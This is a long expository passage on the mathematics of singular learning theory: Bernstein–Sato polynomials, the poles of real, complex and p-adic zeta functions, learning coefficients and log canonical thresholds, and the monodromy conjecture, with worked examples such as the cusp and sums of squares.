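In all three cases P is, up to a constant, f with each variable replaced by the corresponding derivative. This works because of symmetry, which was the basis of Sato's theory. The function Δf^(s+1) does not change under rotations, and doubling w multiplies it by 2^(2s). Only constant multiples of f^s have both properties, so we only need to calculate the constant. Cayley's identity for the determinant of an n×n matrix has the same form, with b(s) = (s+1)(s+2)⋯(s+n).

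Finding such an identity does not prove that b(s) has the lowest possible degree, as Àlvarez Montaner and colleagues warn. For x² and a²b², the poles of ζ prove that it does. If x runs over the positive half-line and the prior has a nonzero value and slope at zero, ζ has poles at −½ and −1. The integral of K^(z+1) P*φ is finite at both points, so b must be zero at both. For a²b², a product of two such priors gives double poles, so both roots must be double.

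Àlvarez Montaner and colleagues quote a theorem that b(s) = s+1 only when f has a nonzero gradient at each of its complex zeros. The sum of squares has zero gradient at the origin, so its b has another root besides −1. The same is true of every divergence K that reaches zero in the interior of W, because K has a minimum there and its gradient is therefore zero.

### Why a nonzero b(s) exists

Most functions have no symmetry that suggests an operator. Bernstein's existence proof finds one by counting dimensions. Let f be a polynomial of degree t in d variables, and treat s as a symbol, so that coefficients can be any rational functions of s. Let M be the set of all expressions g f^(s−k), where g is a polynomial and k is a whole number. The derivative of such an expression is

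∂_i (g f^(s−k)) = [f ∂_i g + (s−k) g ∂_i f] f^(s−k−1),

which is again in M. Since differential operators with polynomial coefficients act on M, it is a D-module, the name for a module over the ring of such operators.

Next, to measure the size of M, let Γ_i be the space of expressions g f^(s−i) in which g has degree at most (t+1)i. Multiplying by a variable or differentiating once maps Γ_i into Γ_{i+1}, and the union of the Γ_i is M. The dimension of Γ_i is the number of monomials of degree at most (t+1)i in d variables, which grows like (t+1)^d i^d/d!.

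By Bernstein's inequality, no nonzero finitely generated D-module grows more slowly than i^d. Modules that grow at this minimum rate are called holonomic, and M is one of them. A holonomic module grows approximately as e·i^d/d!, where e is a positive integer. When a holonomic module contains a smaller one, its e is the sum of the e of the smaller module and the e of the quotient. A strictly decreasing chain of submodules of M can therefore have at most (t+1)^d steps.

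Now let M_k be everything that differential operators can produce from f^(s+k). Since f^(s+k+1) is f times f^(s+k), each M_{k+1} lies inside M_k. The sequence M₀, M₁, M₂, … must stop shrinking, so for some k there is an operator Q with

f^(s+k) = Q f^(s+k+1).

Replacing s with s−k gives f^s = Q f^(s+1), where the coefficients of the new Q are still rational in s. Multiplying by their common denominator b(s) makes them polynomial and produces the functional equation.

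This count relies on the degree of f, so it does not apply to a general power series. Jan-Erik Björk proved that every holomorphic function has a b-function near each point (Takeuchi, 2026, *The Legend of Masaki Kashiwara and Algebraic Analysis*). An analytic K extends to complex parameters near each point of W₀, so it has a local b-function there. The operator P might have complex coefficients, but Saito shows that replacing them with their real parts gives an operator that satisfies the same equation. Since W₀ is compact, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it, and the least common multiple of their b-functions works for all of them.

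### Kashiwara's theorem on the roots

Masaki Kashiwara proved in 1976 that the roots of b are all negative rational numbers. The dimension count alone would allow irrational or complex roots. Together with the continuation argument, Kashiwara's theorem implies that every pole of ζ is a negative rational number when the prior is smooth and vanishes near the boundary.

Kashiwara's proof uses resolution of singularities. In resolved coordinates the function is a monomial, whose b-function is explicit. Kashiwara developed a theory of direct images to carry D-modules back along the resolution map to the original coordinates. In 1989 Lichtin refined the result by showing that every root has the form −(h+1+i)/N, where N and h are the exponents of the function and the Jacobian in a complex resolution and i = 0, 1, 2, …. So Bernstein's method continues the zeta function without resolution, but the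 known proof that its poles are rational depends on Hironaka's theorem.

### Where each proof is stronger

The b-function can give a shorter list of possible poles. The cusp regression has K = f² with f = a² − b³, and its resolution took three blow-ups. For a sum or difference of two powers x^p and y^q, a formula in Àlvarez Montaner and colleagues gives the root −1 and the roots −(i/p + j/q), where i runs from 1 to p−1 and j from 1 to q−1. For f the roots are therefore −5/6, −1 and −7/6. Applying the functional equation of f twice gives one for K, with the polynomial b_f(2s) b_f(2s+1). Its roots are

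−5/12, −1/2, −7/12, −11/12, −1 and −13/12,

and all of them are simple.

The resolution allows a pole at every multiple of 1/12 from −5/12 down to −1. The functional equation rules out poles at −2/3, −3/4 and −5/6 for every smooth prior that vanishes near the boundary. It also rules out a double pole at −1/2. Ruling these out with the resolution charts requires checking cancellations one by one. These exclusions leave fewer possible correction terms in the volume and the averaged evidence in learning theory.

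However, finding b(s) is usually harder than finding λ. General algorithms exist, but Àlvarez Montaner and colleagues report that the algorithms' complexity limits them to a few examples. A single chart of a partial resolution gives an upper bound on λ, whereas an incomplete search for P gives no usable result.

Resolution also handles boundaries. In the region with the narrow cusp, the substitution b = a²t simplified K and the boundary together and gave the pole at −3/2, which cannot be found from the b-function of K. Resolution also identifies the largest pole, which the functional equation alone does not, because a root of the b-function need not be a pole, as with −1 in the three-parameter regular model.

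Analyzing the random part of the free energy also requires resolution of singularities, which provides coordinates in which the sampling noise ξ_n has a well-defined limit on W₀. The Bernstein–Sato functional equation relates powers of K but doesn't provide these coordinates.

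## Which roots of the Bernstein–Sato polynomial are poles?

The functional equation limits where ζ can have poles, but a root of b need not be a pole. The value that matters for learning, −λ, is always a root of b but not always the largest one, because b also depends on the zeros of K at complex parameter values. We assume that the prior is smooth and vanishes near the boundary of W unless an example specifies a different prior.

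### From a pole back to a root

The functional equation gives the analytic continuation of ζ as a convergent integral divided by b(z) b(z+1) ⋯ b(z+r−1), so every pole is a root of b minus a nonnegative integer.

Xinyu Lin proves this in *The Bernstein–Sato polynomial of the Hankel determinant* (2026) for integrals over a single connected component of the region where a polynomial is positive. This result covers the product model with non-negative weights, because the open quadrant a, b > 0 is a component of the region where a²b² > 0. It is stronger than the statement for the whole plane, where poles from different quadrants can cancel.

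The shift is necessary because, with K = w² and a Gaussian prior, ζ has poles at −1/2, −3/2, −5/2 and so on, while b has only the roots −1/2 and −1.

A pole does not reveal its own shift, so finding the root behind it takes more information. Lin's main result is an example. A Hankel matrix has equal entries wherever the row and column numbers have the same sum, so a 3×3 one has five free entries, and its determinant f is a cubic polynomial in them. Lin integrates f^s, with an exponential weight, over the positive definite Hankel matrices. The answer is a product and quotient of Gamma functions, and the factor Γ(3s+5) gives it poles at −5/3 and −7/3. The pole at −7/3 could come from a root at −7/3, −4/3 or −1/3. However, Lichtin's list of possible roots, computed from a resolution of f, contains no fraction with denominator 3 above −5/3. So −7/3 is itself a root, and the same reasoning applies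 to −5/3. The full polynomial is

b(s) = (s+1)(s+3/2)(s+5/3)(s+7/3),

and Lin finds the corresponding formula for Hankel matrices of every size.

### Roots that leave no pole

In general the poles are only a subset of the shifted roots, although the survey by Budur, van der Veer and colleagues (2024), in *Bernstein-Sato ideals*, describes the two sets as equal. For K = w², the root −1 is never a pole when w can have either sign, because the contributions from w > 0 and w < 0 cancel there. If w must be non-negative, −1 is a pole exactly when the prior has a nonzero slope at zero.

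The cusp regression, with K = (a² − b³)², also has a root whose pole depends on the prior. The scaling argument for this model allows a pole at −7/12 only from the Taylor term of φ that is linear in b. Carrying out the integral shows that ζ behaves there like

−2.04 · ∂φ/∂b(0,0) / (z + 7/12).

A prior that is flat near the cusp has no pole at −7/12, and any prior with a slope in the b direction does.

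Shifting a root downwards does not always produce a pole either. In a regular model with three parameters, K = r² and b(s) = (s+1)(s+3/2). In polar coordinates, the odd-degree Taylor terms of the prior average to zero over each sphere, and the even-degree terms give poles at −3/2, −5/2, −7/2 and so on. None of these is an integer, so neither the root −1 nor any of its downward integer shifts is a pole of ζ.

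### Why −λ is always a root

Saito proved that −λ cannot disappear in this way. The proof needs only one round of the functional equation:

b(z) ζ(z) = ∫ K^(z+1) P*(z)φ dw.

Suppose the prior is positive where K^(−λ) first fails to be integrable, and let z decrease to −λ. Then ζ(z) tends to infinity, because its integrand is non-negative and its integral diverges at −λ. On the right side of the equation, the exponent tends to 1 − λ, which is above −λ, so K^(z+1) is still integrable. Since P*(z)φ is bounded, the right side stays finite. The left side, b(z)ζ(z), must therefore stay finite too, which requires b(−λ) = 0.

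By the same equation, b must vanish at −λ to order at least m, because ζ grows like 1/(z+λ)^m near −λ. Saito notes this in a remark. For the product model, b(s) = (s+1)²(s+½)², and the pole at −½ has order 2, equal to the multiplicity of the root.

The multiplicity of a root of b(s) can exceed the order of the corresponding pole, as it does for a regular model with two parameters. With K = a² + b², b(s) = (s+1)², but the pole at −1 is simple. Over the complex numbers, a² + b² factors as (a+ib)(a−ib), so its zero set is two crossing lines, like that of the product ab, but the only real point on those lines is the origin. Using the root's multiplicity as the pole's order m would wrongly subtract log log n from the free energy, an error of 2.2 nats at n = 10,000.

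Saito's Theorem 2 includes a broader claim about real jumping numbers, the exponents α at which |g|K^(−α) stops being locally integrable for some analytic function g. It states that −α is a root of the Bernstein–Sato polynomial whenever α < λ + 1. This is correct for K = w² and g = w, where α = 1. It fails for K = a² + b² and g = a, where α = 3/2 but the polynomial's only root is −1. The proof assumes that the integral of K^z gφ becomes infinite at −α. Positivity ensures this when g = 1, which gives the root −λ. When g = a, the contributions from positive and negative a cancel at leading order.

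### Why −λ need not be the largest root

A regular model with four parameters has K = w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + w₄² and b(s) = (s+1)(s+2). Its learning coefficient is 2, so −λ is the smaller root. One round of the functional equation shows what happens at each:

4(z+1)(z+2) ζ(z) = ∫ K^(z+1) Δφ dw.

At z = −1 the right side is ∫ Δφ dw, which is zero for every φ that vanishes near the boundary, so ζ has no pole there. At z = −2 it is ∫ Δφ/r² dw = −4π²φ(0), and ζ behaves like π²φ(0)/(z+2).

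If we took λ from the largest root, we would get 1 instead of 2 and halve the leading penalty, from 18.4 to 9.2 at n = 10,000. The error grows with the number of parameters. With 100 parameters, b(s) = (s+1)(s+50), so the largest root is still −1 but λ is 50.

Some misleading roots come from complex zeros far from any real parameter, and a local b-function removes them. For example, w²(1+w²)³ has λ = 1/2, but its global b-function has the larger root −1/3, from the triple zeros at w = ±i. The local b-function at w = 0 equals that of w², so its largest root is −1/2. A local b-function does not help in the four-parameter model, because the complex zeros of K pass through the true parameter.

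### The theorem over the complex numbers

For a function f of complex variables, the corresponding zeta function is the integral of |f|^(2s) φ over ℂᵈ. Its largest pole is −lct(f), where lct(f) is the complex log canonical threshold, and the integral first diverges there as s decreases. Theorem 10.6 of Kollár's *Singularities of pairs* states that this pole is always the largest root of b.

Half of the proof is Saito's argument in complex form. Multiplying the functional equation by its complex conjugate gives, for real s,

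|b(s)|² ∫ |f|^(2s) φ = ∫ |f|^(2s+2) Qφ,

where Q is a differential operator. As s falls to −lct(f), the integral on the left becomes infinite while the right side stays finite, so −lct(f) is a root.

The other half must show that b has no root above −lct(f). If b had such a root t, the right side would be zero at s = t for every φ. Kollár calls this a rare accident but notes that the equation alone cannot rule it out. Over the real numbers, this does happen in the four-parameter model, where ∫ Δφ dw is zero for every φ at z = −1.

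Kollár uses Lichtin's theorem to show that, over the complex numbers, no root is larger than −lct(f). By the theorem, every root has the form −(h+1+i)/N, where i is a nonnegative integer and N and h are the exponents of f and the Jacobian along some component of a complex resolution. The threshold lct(f) is the minimum of (h+1)/N over these components, while the real threshold λ is the minimum over only the components with real points. In the four-parameter model, blowing up the origin creates a component with ratio (3+1)/2 = 2. The rest of the complex zero set has ratio 1 and contains no real points, so it contributes a root of b but no pole of the real zeta function.

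### The minimal exponent

Since −1 is always a root, it can be the largest root even when a smaller one is more informative. Dividing by s+1 gives the reduced Bernstein–Sato polynomial b(s)/(s+1), and the negative of its largest root is the minimal exponent α̃. The complex threshold is the smaller of 1 and α̃. For a sum of four squares, the reduced polynomial is s+2, so α̃ = 2, which equals λ.

Popa (2018), in *D-modules in birational geometry*, quotes a formula for α̃ when the polynomial is weighted homogeneous with an isolated singularity. Each variable gets a weight so that every monomial has total weight 1, and α̃ is the sum of these weights. For K = a² + b⁴ + c⁶ the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/6, so α̃ = 11/12. Rescaling each parameter by t raised to its weight shows that V(t) is proportional to t^(11/12), so α̃ = λ here too.

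Whenever λ differs from 1, −λ is still a root after the division, so α̃ is at most λ. The two can differ. Consider the regression

y = (a² + b² + c²)x₁ + a³x₂ + noise,

with uncorrelated inputs of mean square 1, noise variance 1/2 and a true function of zero. Its divergence is K = (a² + b² + c²)² + a⁶. Near the origin K lies between r⁴ and 2r⁴, so λ = 3/4.

A construction of Saito's shows that the complex threshold is smaller. Blowing up the origin gives K the exponent 4 and the Jacobian the exponent 2, so the ratio is (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. The next blow-up, centred on the curve of directions where a² + b² + c² = 0, gives exponents 6 and 3, so the ratio is (3 + 1)/6 = 2/3. This curve has no real points, so the second ratio bounds lct(K) and α̃ above by 2/3 but does not affect λ.

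No general formula gives α̃ from a resolution. Kollár points out that the natural candidate, the smallest ratio (h+1)/N among the components created over the singular points, depends on the resolution. This ratio is still a lower bound on α̃ if the zero set has no repeated components and becomes smooth in the resolution. *Estimates for roots of Bernstein-Sato polynomials via log resolutions by orbifolds* (Lee, 2026) extends this bound and Lichtin's list to substitutions that identify points under a finite symmetry. For the cusp a² − b³, one chart is a = u³v, b = u², which gives u⁶(v² − 1) and a Jacobian proportional to u⁴. Changing the signs of u and v together gives the same a and b, so an ordinary resolution does not allow this substitution. With Lee's theorem, this single weighted blow-up gives the same list of possible roots as the three ordinary blow-ups. It also gives a lower bound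 of 5/6, which is the exact value of α̃.

### Exact shifts and orders over the complex numbers

Four squares with Gaussian weights show how much the real and complex zeta functions can differ. They are

Γ(z+2) over ℝ⁴ and 4^s Γ(s+1) Γ(s+2) over ℂ⁴.

The real function has simple poles at −2, −3, −4 and so on. The complex function has a simple pole at −1 and double poles at −2, −3, −4 and so on.

The factor Γ(s+1) has a pole at every negative integer, so we divide by it and study the poles that remain. In *Archimedean zeta functions, singularities, and Hodge theory*, Dougal Davis, András Lőrincz and Ruijie Yang prove that the largest remaining pole is always −α̃. Its order equals the multiplicity of −α̃ as a root of the reduced polynomial. For a sum of four squares, the division leaves 4^s Γ(s+2), which has its largest pole at −2, and that pole is simple.

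They also show that other roots need not be poles. François Loeser asked in 1985 whether every root of b is a pole of the complex zeta function. If −α is a simple root with α between 0 and 1, and some differential operator turns f^(−α+1) into f^(−α), then −α is not a pole. An earlier example of Saito's, a function of three variables with an isolated singularity, meets these conditions at α = 13/30, so the answer to Loeser's question is no.

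Daniel Barlet proved in 1984 that every root becomes a pole after some downward shift by a whole number. Lőrincz and Yang (2026), in *Filtrations on D-modules and multiplicities of roots of Bernstein-Sato polynomials*, show that this happens no later than the lowest root in the same group, where a group contains all the roots that differ by whole numbers. That lowest root and all its downward whole-number shifts are poles of the same order. Only the finitely many positions between the highest and lowest roots of each group remain uncertain.

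The common order can exceed the multiplicity of every root in the group. For a sum of four squares, the roots −1 and −2 are both simple, but all the poles from −2 downwards are double. Lőrincz and Yang obtain the order from the b-function of a sufficiently high power of f. Here f² is enough, because its b-function has −1 as a double root.

Most of these results have no real counterpart:

| Statement | Complex zeta function | Real zeta function |
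|---|---|---|
| Every pole is a root of b shifted down by a whole number | True | True |
| Minus the threshold is a root of b | True | True |
| Minus the threshold is the largest root | True | False for four squares |
| The largest pole's order equals its multiplicity as a root | True | Only "at most"; smaller for a² + b² |
| −α̃ is a pole | True | False for (a² + b² + c²)² + a⁶ |
| Every root becomes a pole after enough downward shifts | True | False for three squares |

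### How far b narrows the search for λ

Two models can have the same b-function but different learning coefficients. Compare the regressions

y = (ab + cd)x + noise and y = (a² + b² + c² + d²)x + noise,

where the true function is zero. The first is a linear network with two hidden units. Replacing a and b with a + ib and a − ib turns ab into a² + b², and the same substitution works for c and d. A complex linear change of coordinates preserves the functional equation, so the two divergences have the same b-function, with roots −1/2, −1 (double) and −3/2.

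In the first model, the real parameters satisfying ab + cd = 0 form a surface that is smooth away from the origin. Near its smooth points, K is the square of a local coordinate, so λ = 1/2. In the second model, K = r⁴, which is zero only at the origin, and λ = 1. The leading penalties at n = 10,000 are 4.6 and 9.2, but no procedure that uses only b can tell the two models apart.

The polynomial b gives a finite list of possible values for λ. In these two models, λ must be 1/2, 1 or 3/2, so a numerical estimate with an error below 0.25 is enough to identify it. General algorithms for computing b have existed since the 1990s, when Toshinori Oaku found one based on non-commutative Gröbner bases, as Budur and colleagues recount. If such an algorithm finishes, its result can be used to turn a rough estimate of λ into an exact value.

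Upper bounds on λ shorten the list further. For the cusp regression, the two largest roots of the six-root polynomial found earlier are −5/12 and −1/2, and a divisibility rule in Lőrincz and Yang confirms that this polynomial is the exact b-function of K. At any smooth point of the curve a² = b³, K is the square of a coordinate, so λ is at most 1/2. This leaves only 5/12 and 1/2, which are 1/12 apart, so an estimate of λ must be accurate to within about 0.04 to distinguish them. Alternatively, a single chart from the third blow-up proves that λ is at most 5/12, and since no smaller value is on the list, λ = 5/12.

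## What do Igusa's p-adic zeta functions share with the learning one?

Igusa's zeta functions replace the ordinary size of a number with a measure of how many times a prime divides it. In number theory, where they originated, they encode how many solutions a polynomial equation has in modular arithmetic. According to *An introduction to p-adic and motivic zeta functions and the monodromy conjecture* (2009), André Weil introduced them, and Jun-ichi Igusa studied them as part of a theory that also covers real and complex integrals. Resolution of singularities gives the possible poles in the p-adic, real and complex cases.

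### Size as divisibility

Let p be a prime number, unrelated to the density p(x|w). A p-adic integer is a base-p expansion that may have infinitely many digits,

x = a₀ + a₁p + a₂p² + …,

where each digit is between 0 and p−1. Its p-adic absolute value |x|_p is p^(−j), where p^j is the highest power of p that divides x, and |0|_p = 0. With p = 3, for example, |18|₃ = 1/9, because 9 divides 18 and 27 does not. A number is small in this sense if a high power of p divides it.

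The set of p-adic integers, ℤ_p, has a uniform probability measure, which amounts to drawing every digit independently and uniformly. The power p^j divides x when the first j digits are zero, so this happens with probability p^(−j). For a polynomial f in d variables with integer coefficients, Igusa's zeta function is

Z_p(s) = ∫ |f(x)|_p^s dx, taken over ℤ_p^d.

Igusa's p-adic zeta function has the same form as the learning zeta function, with |f|_p in place of K and the uniform measure in place of the prior.

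Whether p^k divides f(x) depends only on the first k digits of each variable, that is, on x modulo p^k. Let M_k be the number of solutions of f = 0 modulo p^k. The probability that |f(x)|_p is at most p^(−k) is then M_k/p^(dk), the fraction of residues that are solutions. This fraction, written V(p^(−k)) below, is the p-adic version of the volume of near-optimal parameters. Since |f|_p takes no nonzero values other than powers of p,

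Z_p(s) = Σ_{k≥0} [V(p^(−k)) − V(p^(−k−1))] p^(−ks).

The solution counts therefore determine the zeta function, and the zeta function determines the counts.

### The function x²

The probability that exactly j factors of p divide x is p^(−j)(1 − 1/p), and |x²|_p^s is then p^(−2js). Adding over j gives a geometric series:

∫ |x²|_p^s dx = (1 − 1/p) Σ_{j≥0} p^(−j(1+2s)) = (1 − 1/p)/(1 − p^(−1−2s)).

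The congruence x² ≡ 0 modulo p^k holds exactly when p^⌈k/2⌉ divides x, where ⌈k/2⌉ is k/2 rounded up. It therefore has p^⌊k/2⌋ solutions modulo p^k, where ⌊k/2⌋ is k/2 rounded down. For example, the solutions modulo 81 = 3⁴ are the nine multiples of 9.

Let t = p^(−k). The fraction of residues mod p^k that solve x² ≡ 0 is t^(1/2) when k is even and t^(1/2)/√p when k is odd. For the real function x² on [0,1], V(t) = t^(1/2) for every t from 0 to 1. The exponent is 1/2 in both cases, and both zeta functions have a pole at −1/2.

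The difference between even and odd k comes from additional poles. The denominator 1 − p^(−1−2s) is zero at −1/2 and also at −1/2 + πij/log p for every whole number j, because p^(−s) does not change when s moves by 2πi/log p. As a function of p^(−s), the integral has just two poles, at √p and −√p. The second contributes a term with the sign (−1)^k:

V(p^(−k)) = p^(−k/2) · ½[(1 + 1/√p) + (−1)^k (1 − 1/√p)].

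The learning zeta function has only real poles, so its volume law has no such oscillation.

For f = x, the integral is (1 − 1/p) times 1/(1 − p^(−(s+1))). The second factor is the one for p in Euler's product formula for Riemann's zeta function at s + 1.

### Logarithms and second terms

The resemblance extends beyond the leading exponent to the logarithmic factor. For even k, p^k divides a²b² when a and b together have at least k/2 factors of p. Adding the probabilities gives a fraction of p^(−k/2) [1 + (1 − 1/p)k/2]. Since k = log(1/t)/log p, the factor k corresponds to the logarithm in the real volume.

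*The asymptotic behaviour of the number of solutions of polynomial congruences* (Segers, 2012) gives exact counts of the solutions of a² − b³ ≡ 0 mod p^k, the congruence for the cusp, for every prime p. When k = 6e, (p+1)p^(7e−1) − p^(6e−1) of the p^(12e) pairs of residues are solutions.

| Function | Real volume of the set where its absolute value is below t | Fraction of solutions modulo p^k, with t = p^(−k) |
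|---|---|---|
| x² on [0,1] | t^(1/2) | t^(1/2), for even k |
| a²b² on [0,1]² | t^(1/2) (1 + ½ log(1/t)) | t^(1/2) (1 + ½(1 − 1/p)k), for even k |
| a² − b³ on [−1,1]² | about 1.99 t^(5/6) − t | (1 + 1/p) t^(5/6) − t/p, for k divisible by 6 |

For the cusp, even the second term has the same sign in both cases. The coefficients differ, and in the p-adic case they also depend on k modulo 6.

Segers proves a general version of this law. The largest real part of a pole gives the exponent. Among the poles with that real part, the largest order m gives a polynomial in k of degree m − 1. Segers wrote the paper because many authors had mentioned the connection without stating it precisely.

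### What resolution gives in each setting

Igusa proved that Z_p is always a rational function of p^(−s), so a finite amount of data determines the solution counts for every k. Borevich and Shafarevich had conjectured that the generating series of these counts is rational (Nguyen and Yasuda, 2026, *On Igusa's conjectures for weighted homogeneous polynomials with isolated singularities*).

The proof follows the real one. A resolution turns f into a monomial in each chart, with exponent N for f and h for the Jacobian along a given component. Each coordinate then contributes an integral like the one for x²:

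∫ |u|_p^(Ns+h) du = (1 − 1/p)/(1 − p^(−(Ns+h+1))), taken over ℤ_p.

The possible poles are −(h+1)/N + 2πij/(N log p), where j is any integer. As in the real case, the integrand is non-negative, so the smallest ratio (h+1)/N always gives a pole.

The real zeta function also has candidate poles further to the left, at −(h+1+i)/N, from the higher Taylor terms of the prior. The p-adic integral has none of these because its test functions, which take the place of the prior, are locally constant and so have only a constant term. For a² − b³, the p-adic poles have only two real parts, −5/6 and −1, whereas the real poles can continue to the left without end. Segers also proved that for two or more variables no p-adic pole has a real part below −d/2.

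### Which components have p-adic points

Only components with real points affect λ, and only components with p-adic points affect Z_p. For a² + b², the order of the pole at −1 therefore depends on the prime p. If p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, then −1 has a p-adic square root, so a² + b² factors into two linear terms. The fraction of solutions modulo p^k is the same as for the product ab, p^(−k)[1 + k(1 − 1/p)], and the pole is double. If p leaves remainder 3, then p divides a² + b² only when it divides both a and b. The origin is then the only p-adic zero, the fraction is p^(−k) for even k, and the pole is simple. The zeta function of the real function a² + b², the divergence of a regular model with two parameters, also has a simple pole at −1.

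With four squares, even the exponent can differ from its value over the reals. A regular model with four parameters has λ = 2. For every odd prime p, however, a sum of four squares has p-adic zeros other than the origin, and its gradient is nonzero at them. Near these zeros, the fraction of solutions modulo p^k shrinks like p^(−k), so the p-adic exponent is 1. Modulo 3, for example, 33 of the 81 quadruples are solutions. For the prime 2, the exponent is 2, as over the reals, because 8 divides a sum of four squares only if all four numbers are even, which makes the origin the only 2-adic zero.

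A different p-adic quantity, the exponential sum of f modulo p^k, does recover the real exponent in this example. It is the average of exp(2πi f(x)/p^k) over all residues x, and it resembles the averaged evidence Z(n), with an imaginary exponent and p^k in place of n. For f = x² and odd p, its absolute value is p^(−k/2) by Gauss's formula. The sum for four squares is the product of four such sums, so its absolute value is p^(−2k), matching the n^(−2) of the averaged evidence. The pole at −1 has no effect here because, as Nguyen and Yasuda explain, the terms of the exponential sum come from the zeta function multiplied by p^(s+1) − 1 and from variants that include a multiplicative character.

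Igusa conjectured a bound on these sums with the same constant for all large primes. Nguyen and Yasuda prove the bound for weighted homogeneous polynomials with an isolated singularity, under a condition on the degree. The exponent in their bound is the sum of the variables' weights divided by the degree, which is 4/2 = 2 for a sum of four squares.

### The monodromy conjecture

The real zeta function's poles are roots of the Bernstein–Sato polynomial b shifted down by whole numbers. The proof uses integration by parts, which is impossible in the p-adic setting because a complex-valued function of p-adic numbers has no useful derivative. Still, in several complicated examples Igusa found that the real part of every pole was a root of b, with no shift.

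The conjecture that grew out of these examples has a weak and a strong form. The weak form concerns monodromy, which is how the solutions of f(x) = t near a zero of f change as the complex number t circles 0 once. For f = x², the solutions are √t and −√t, and one circuit swaps them. As a linear map, the swap has eigenvalues 1 and −1. In general, the solutions form a space called the Milnor fibre. The circuit induces linear maps on the cohomology of this space, and the eigenvalues of these maps are the monodromy eigenvalues.

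For a polynomial f with rational coefficients and all but finitely many primes, the conjecture predicts that if s₀ is a pole of Z_p, then

- exp(2πi Re s₀) is a monodromy eigenvalue of f (weak form);
- Re s₀ is a root of b (strong form).

For x², the pole at −1/2 gives exp(−πi) = −1, the second eigenvalue of the swap. The strong form implies the weak one because, by a theorem of Kashiwara and Malgrange, the monodromy eigenvalues are exactly the numbers exp(2πiα) for roots α of b.

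Veys illustrates the prediction with f = (y² − x³)² − x⁶y. Six blow-ups resolve this curve and give six candidates for the real parts of poles: −1, −1/2, −5/12, −3/7, −7/15 and −13/30. Only −1, −5/12 and −13/30 are real parts of actual poles, and all three are roots of b. The other three candidates cancel, and none of them gives a monodromy eigenvalue. The converse of the conjecture fails here because b has 19 roots, and the other 16 are not real parts of poles.

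### Topological and motivic versions

Much of the recent work concerns two relatives of Z_p, the topological and motivic zeta functions. The idea for the topological one came from a formula by Jan Denef, which holds for all but finitely many primes:

Z_p(s) = p^(−d) Σ_I #E_I · Π_{i∈I} (p − 1)/(p^(N_i s+h_i+1) − 1).

Here I runs over sets of components of the resolution, including the empty set, and #E_I is the number of points modulo p that lie on every component in I and on no other. Real zeta functions have no such formula, because they depend on the prior throughout the parameter space.

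Denef and François Loeser obtained the topological zeta function by letting p tend to 1 in this formula. Each fraction becomes 1/(N_i s + h_i + 1), and the Euler characteristic of the corresponding complex set replaces the point count. The limit began as a heuristic, but they proved that the result does not depend on the resolution. The topological zeta function is 1/(2s+1) for x² and 1/(2s+1)² for a²b². These happen to equal the learning zeta functions for a uniform prior on [0,1] and [0,1]².

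The motivic zeta function comes from motivic integration, an analogue of p-adic integration that uses formal power series in place of p-adic integers. It records the solution set itself, rather than the number of solutions, as an element of a ring. When a set is cut into two pieces, its element is the sum of theirs. The motivic zeta function determines the topological one and, for all but finitely many primes, the p-adic one. A proof of the conjecture for motivic poles therefore covers the other two versions. The reverse is not true, because a motivic pole can disappear in the topological version, as it does for x₁³ + x₂³ + x₃³ + x₄³ + x₅⁶.

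### What is proved

Loeser proved the strong conjecture for two variables in 1988, but there is still no general proof for three or more. Bath and Veys (2026), in *The strong monodromy conjecture for a class of homogeneous polynomials*, write that "almost nothing is known" in that case, apart from special families. They add a family in three variables, the homogeneous polynomials whose associated projective curve has only quasi-homogeneous singularities. For a polynomial of degree D in this family, earlier results settle every pole except −3/D. Bath and Veys list the cases where −3/D is not a root of b and show that it is not a motivic pole in any of them.

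Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *Remarks on the monodromy conjecture for symmetric determinantal hypersurfaces*, verify the strong form of the conjecture for the determinant of a symmetric matrix. Nguyen and Yasuda study the p-adic zeta functions themselves. For their weighted homogeneous polynomials and large primes, the only possible real parts of the poles are −1 and minus the sum of the weights divided by the degree, and both are roots of b. Their proof uses only one weighted blow-up. *The Multivariable Strong Monodromy Conjecture for Plane Curves* (2026) extends the two-variable result to zeta functions with several exponents.

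The weak form is known for more families. *The local motivic monodromy conjecture for simplicial nondegenerate singularities* (Larson, Payne and Stapledon, 2022) proves it in any number of variables under conditions on the Newton polyhedron, the higher-dimensional version of the Newton polygon. *Denef-Loeser zeta functions of suspensions and Lê-Yomdin singularities* (2026) proves it for the topological zeta functions of Lê–Yomdin surface singularities. That class includes counterexamples to other conjectures, so the paper presents this proof as strong evidence for the general statement.

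Two other papers restrict the poles instead of the polynomial. *The monodromy conjecture for high-order poles, and norms of residue antiderivatives* (Esterov, 2026) proves the strong form for motivic poles of order at least d − 1, where d is the number of variables. The case of order d was already known, because Johannes Nicaise and Chenyang Xu had shown that such a pole is minus the complex threshold. A key step in Esterov's proof is an inequality between the exponents of components that meet at a point. OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra 6.0 found the inequality while working on the case of three variables and an isolated singularity, and Esterov then generalised and simplified the argument in further exchanges with the model. *The monodromy conjecture for remarkable poles* (2026) proves the strong form for a set of motivic poles that Budur and others had singled out, on any smooth complex variety.

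Veys notes that the known proofs are all ad hoc. They compute enough about the poles and the eigenvalues separately to compare them, and nobody has found a conceptual reason for the two to agree.

### Real versions for curves

The topological and motivic zeta functions above use complex points, so they can have poles that the learning zeta function lacks. Real versions avoid this. Jaudon (2026), in *Poles of real motivic zeta functions for curves*, determines all their poles for a real polynomial f in two variables. Apart from a few simple exceptional cases, a pole at the origin comes from one of two sources:

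- a component of the curve f = 0 that has real points, which gives −1/N;
- a component that a blow-up created and that meets the others at least three times, which gives −(h+1)/N. Each pair of complex conjugate intersection points counts as two.

Equivalently, the real poles are the complex poles that also occur as ratios on components with real points.

For x² + y², the complex topological zeta function is 1/(1+s)², and the real one is 1/(1+s). For x⁴ + y⁴, the complex function has poles at −1/2 and −1, but the real one has only −1/2, because the four complex lines of the zero set contain no real points except the origin. With these polynomials as divergences, the largest poles of the real functions agree with the learning theory, which gives λ = 1 and λ = 1/2, both with m = 1.

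### Use in learning theory

Learning theory appears not to have used results on p-adic zeta functions so far. Graziani and *Programs as Singularities*, for example, both define the learning coefficient by a real integral. Counting solutions modulo p^k is not a reliable way to compute λ, because for a sum of four squares the count gives 1 at every odd prime, while λ is 2. A proof of the monodromy conjecture would not change the theory of λ either, since Saito's argument already shows that −λ is a root of b.

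## How does the real threshold differ from the complex log canonical threshold?

The learning coefficient has a complex counterpart, the log canonical threshold lct(f). Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe the literature on the real threshold as sparse compared with that on the complex one. The complex threshold of K equals the learning coefficient for models with two parameters, but can be smaller for models with three or more. Several of the main theorems about the complex threshold also fail over the reals.

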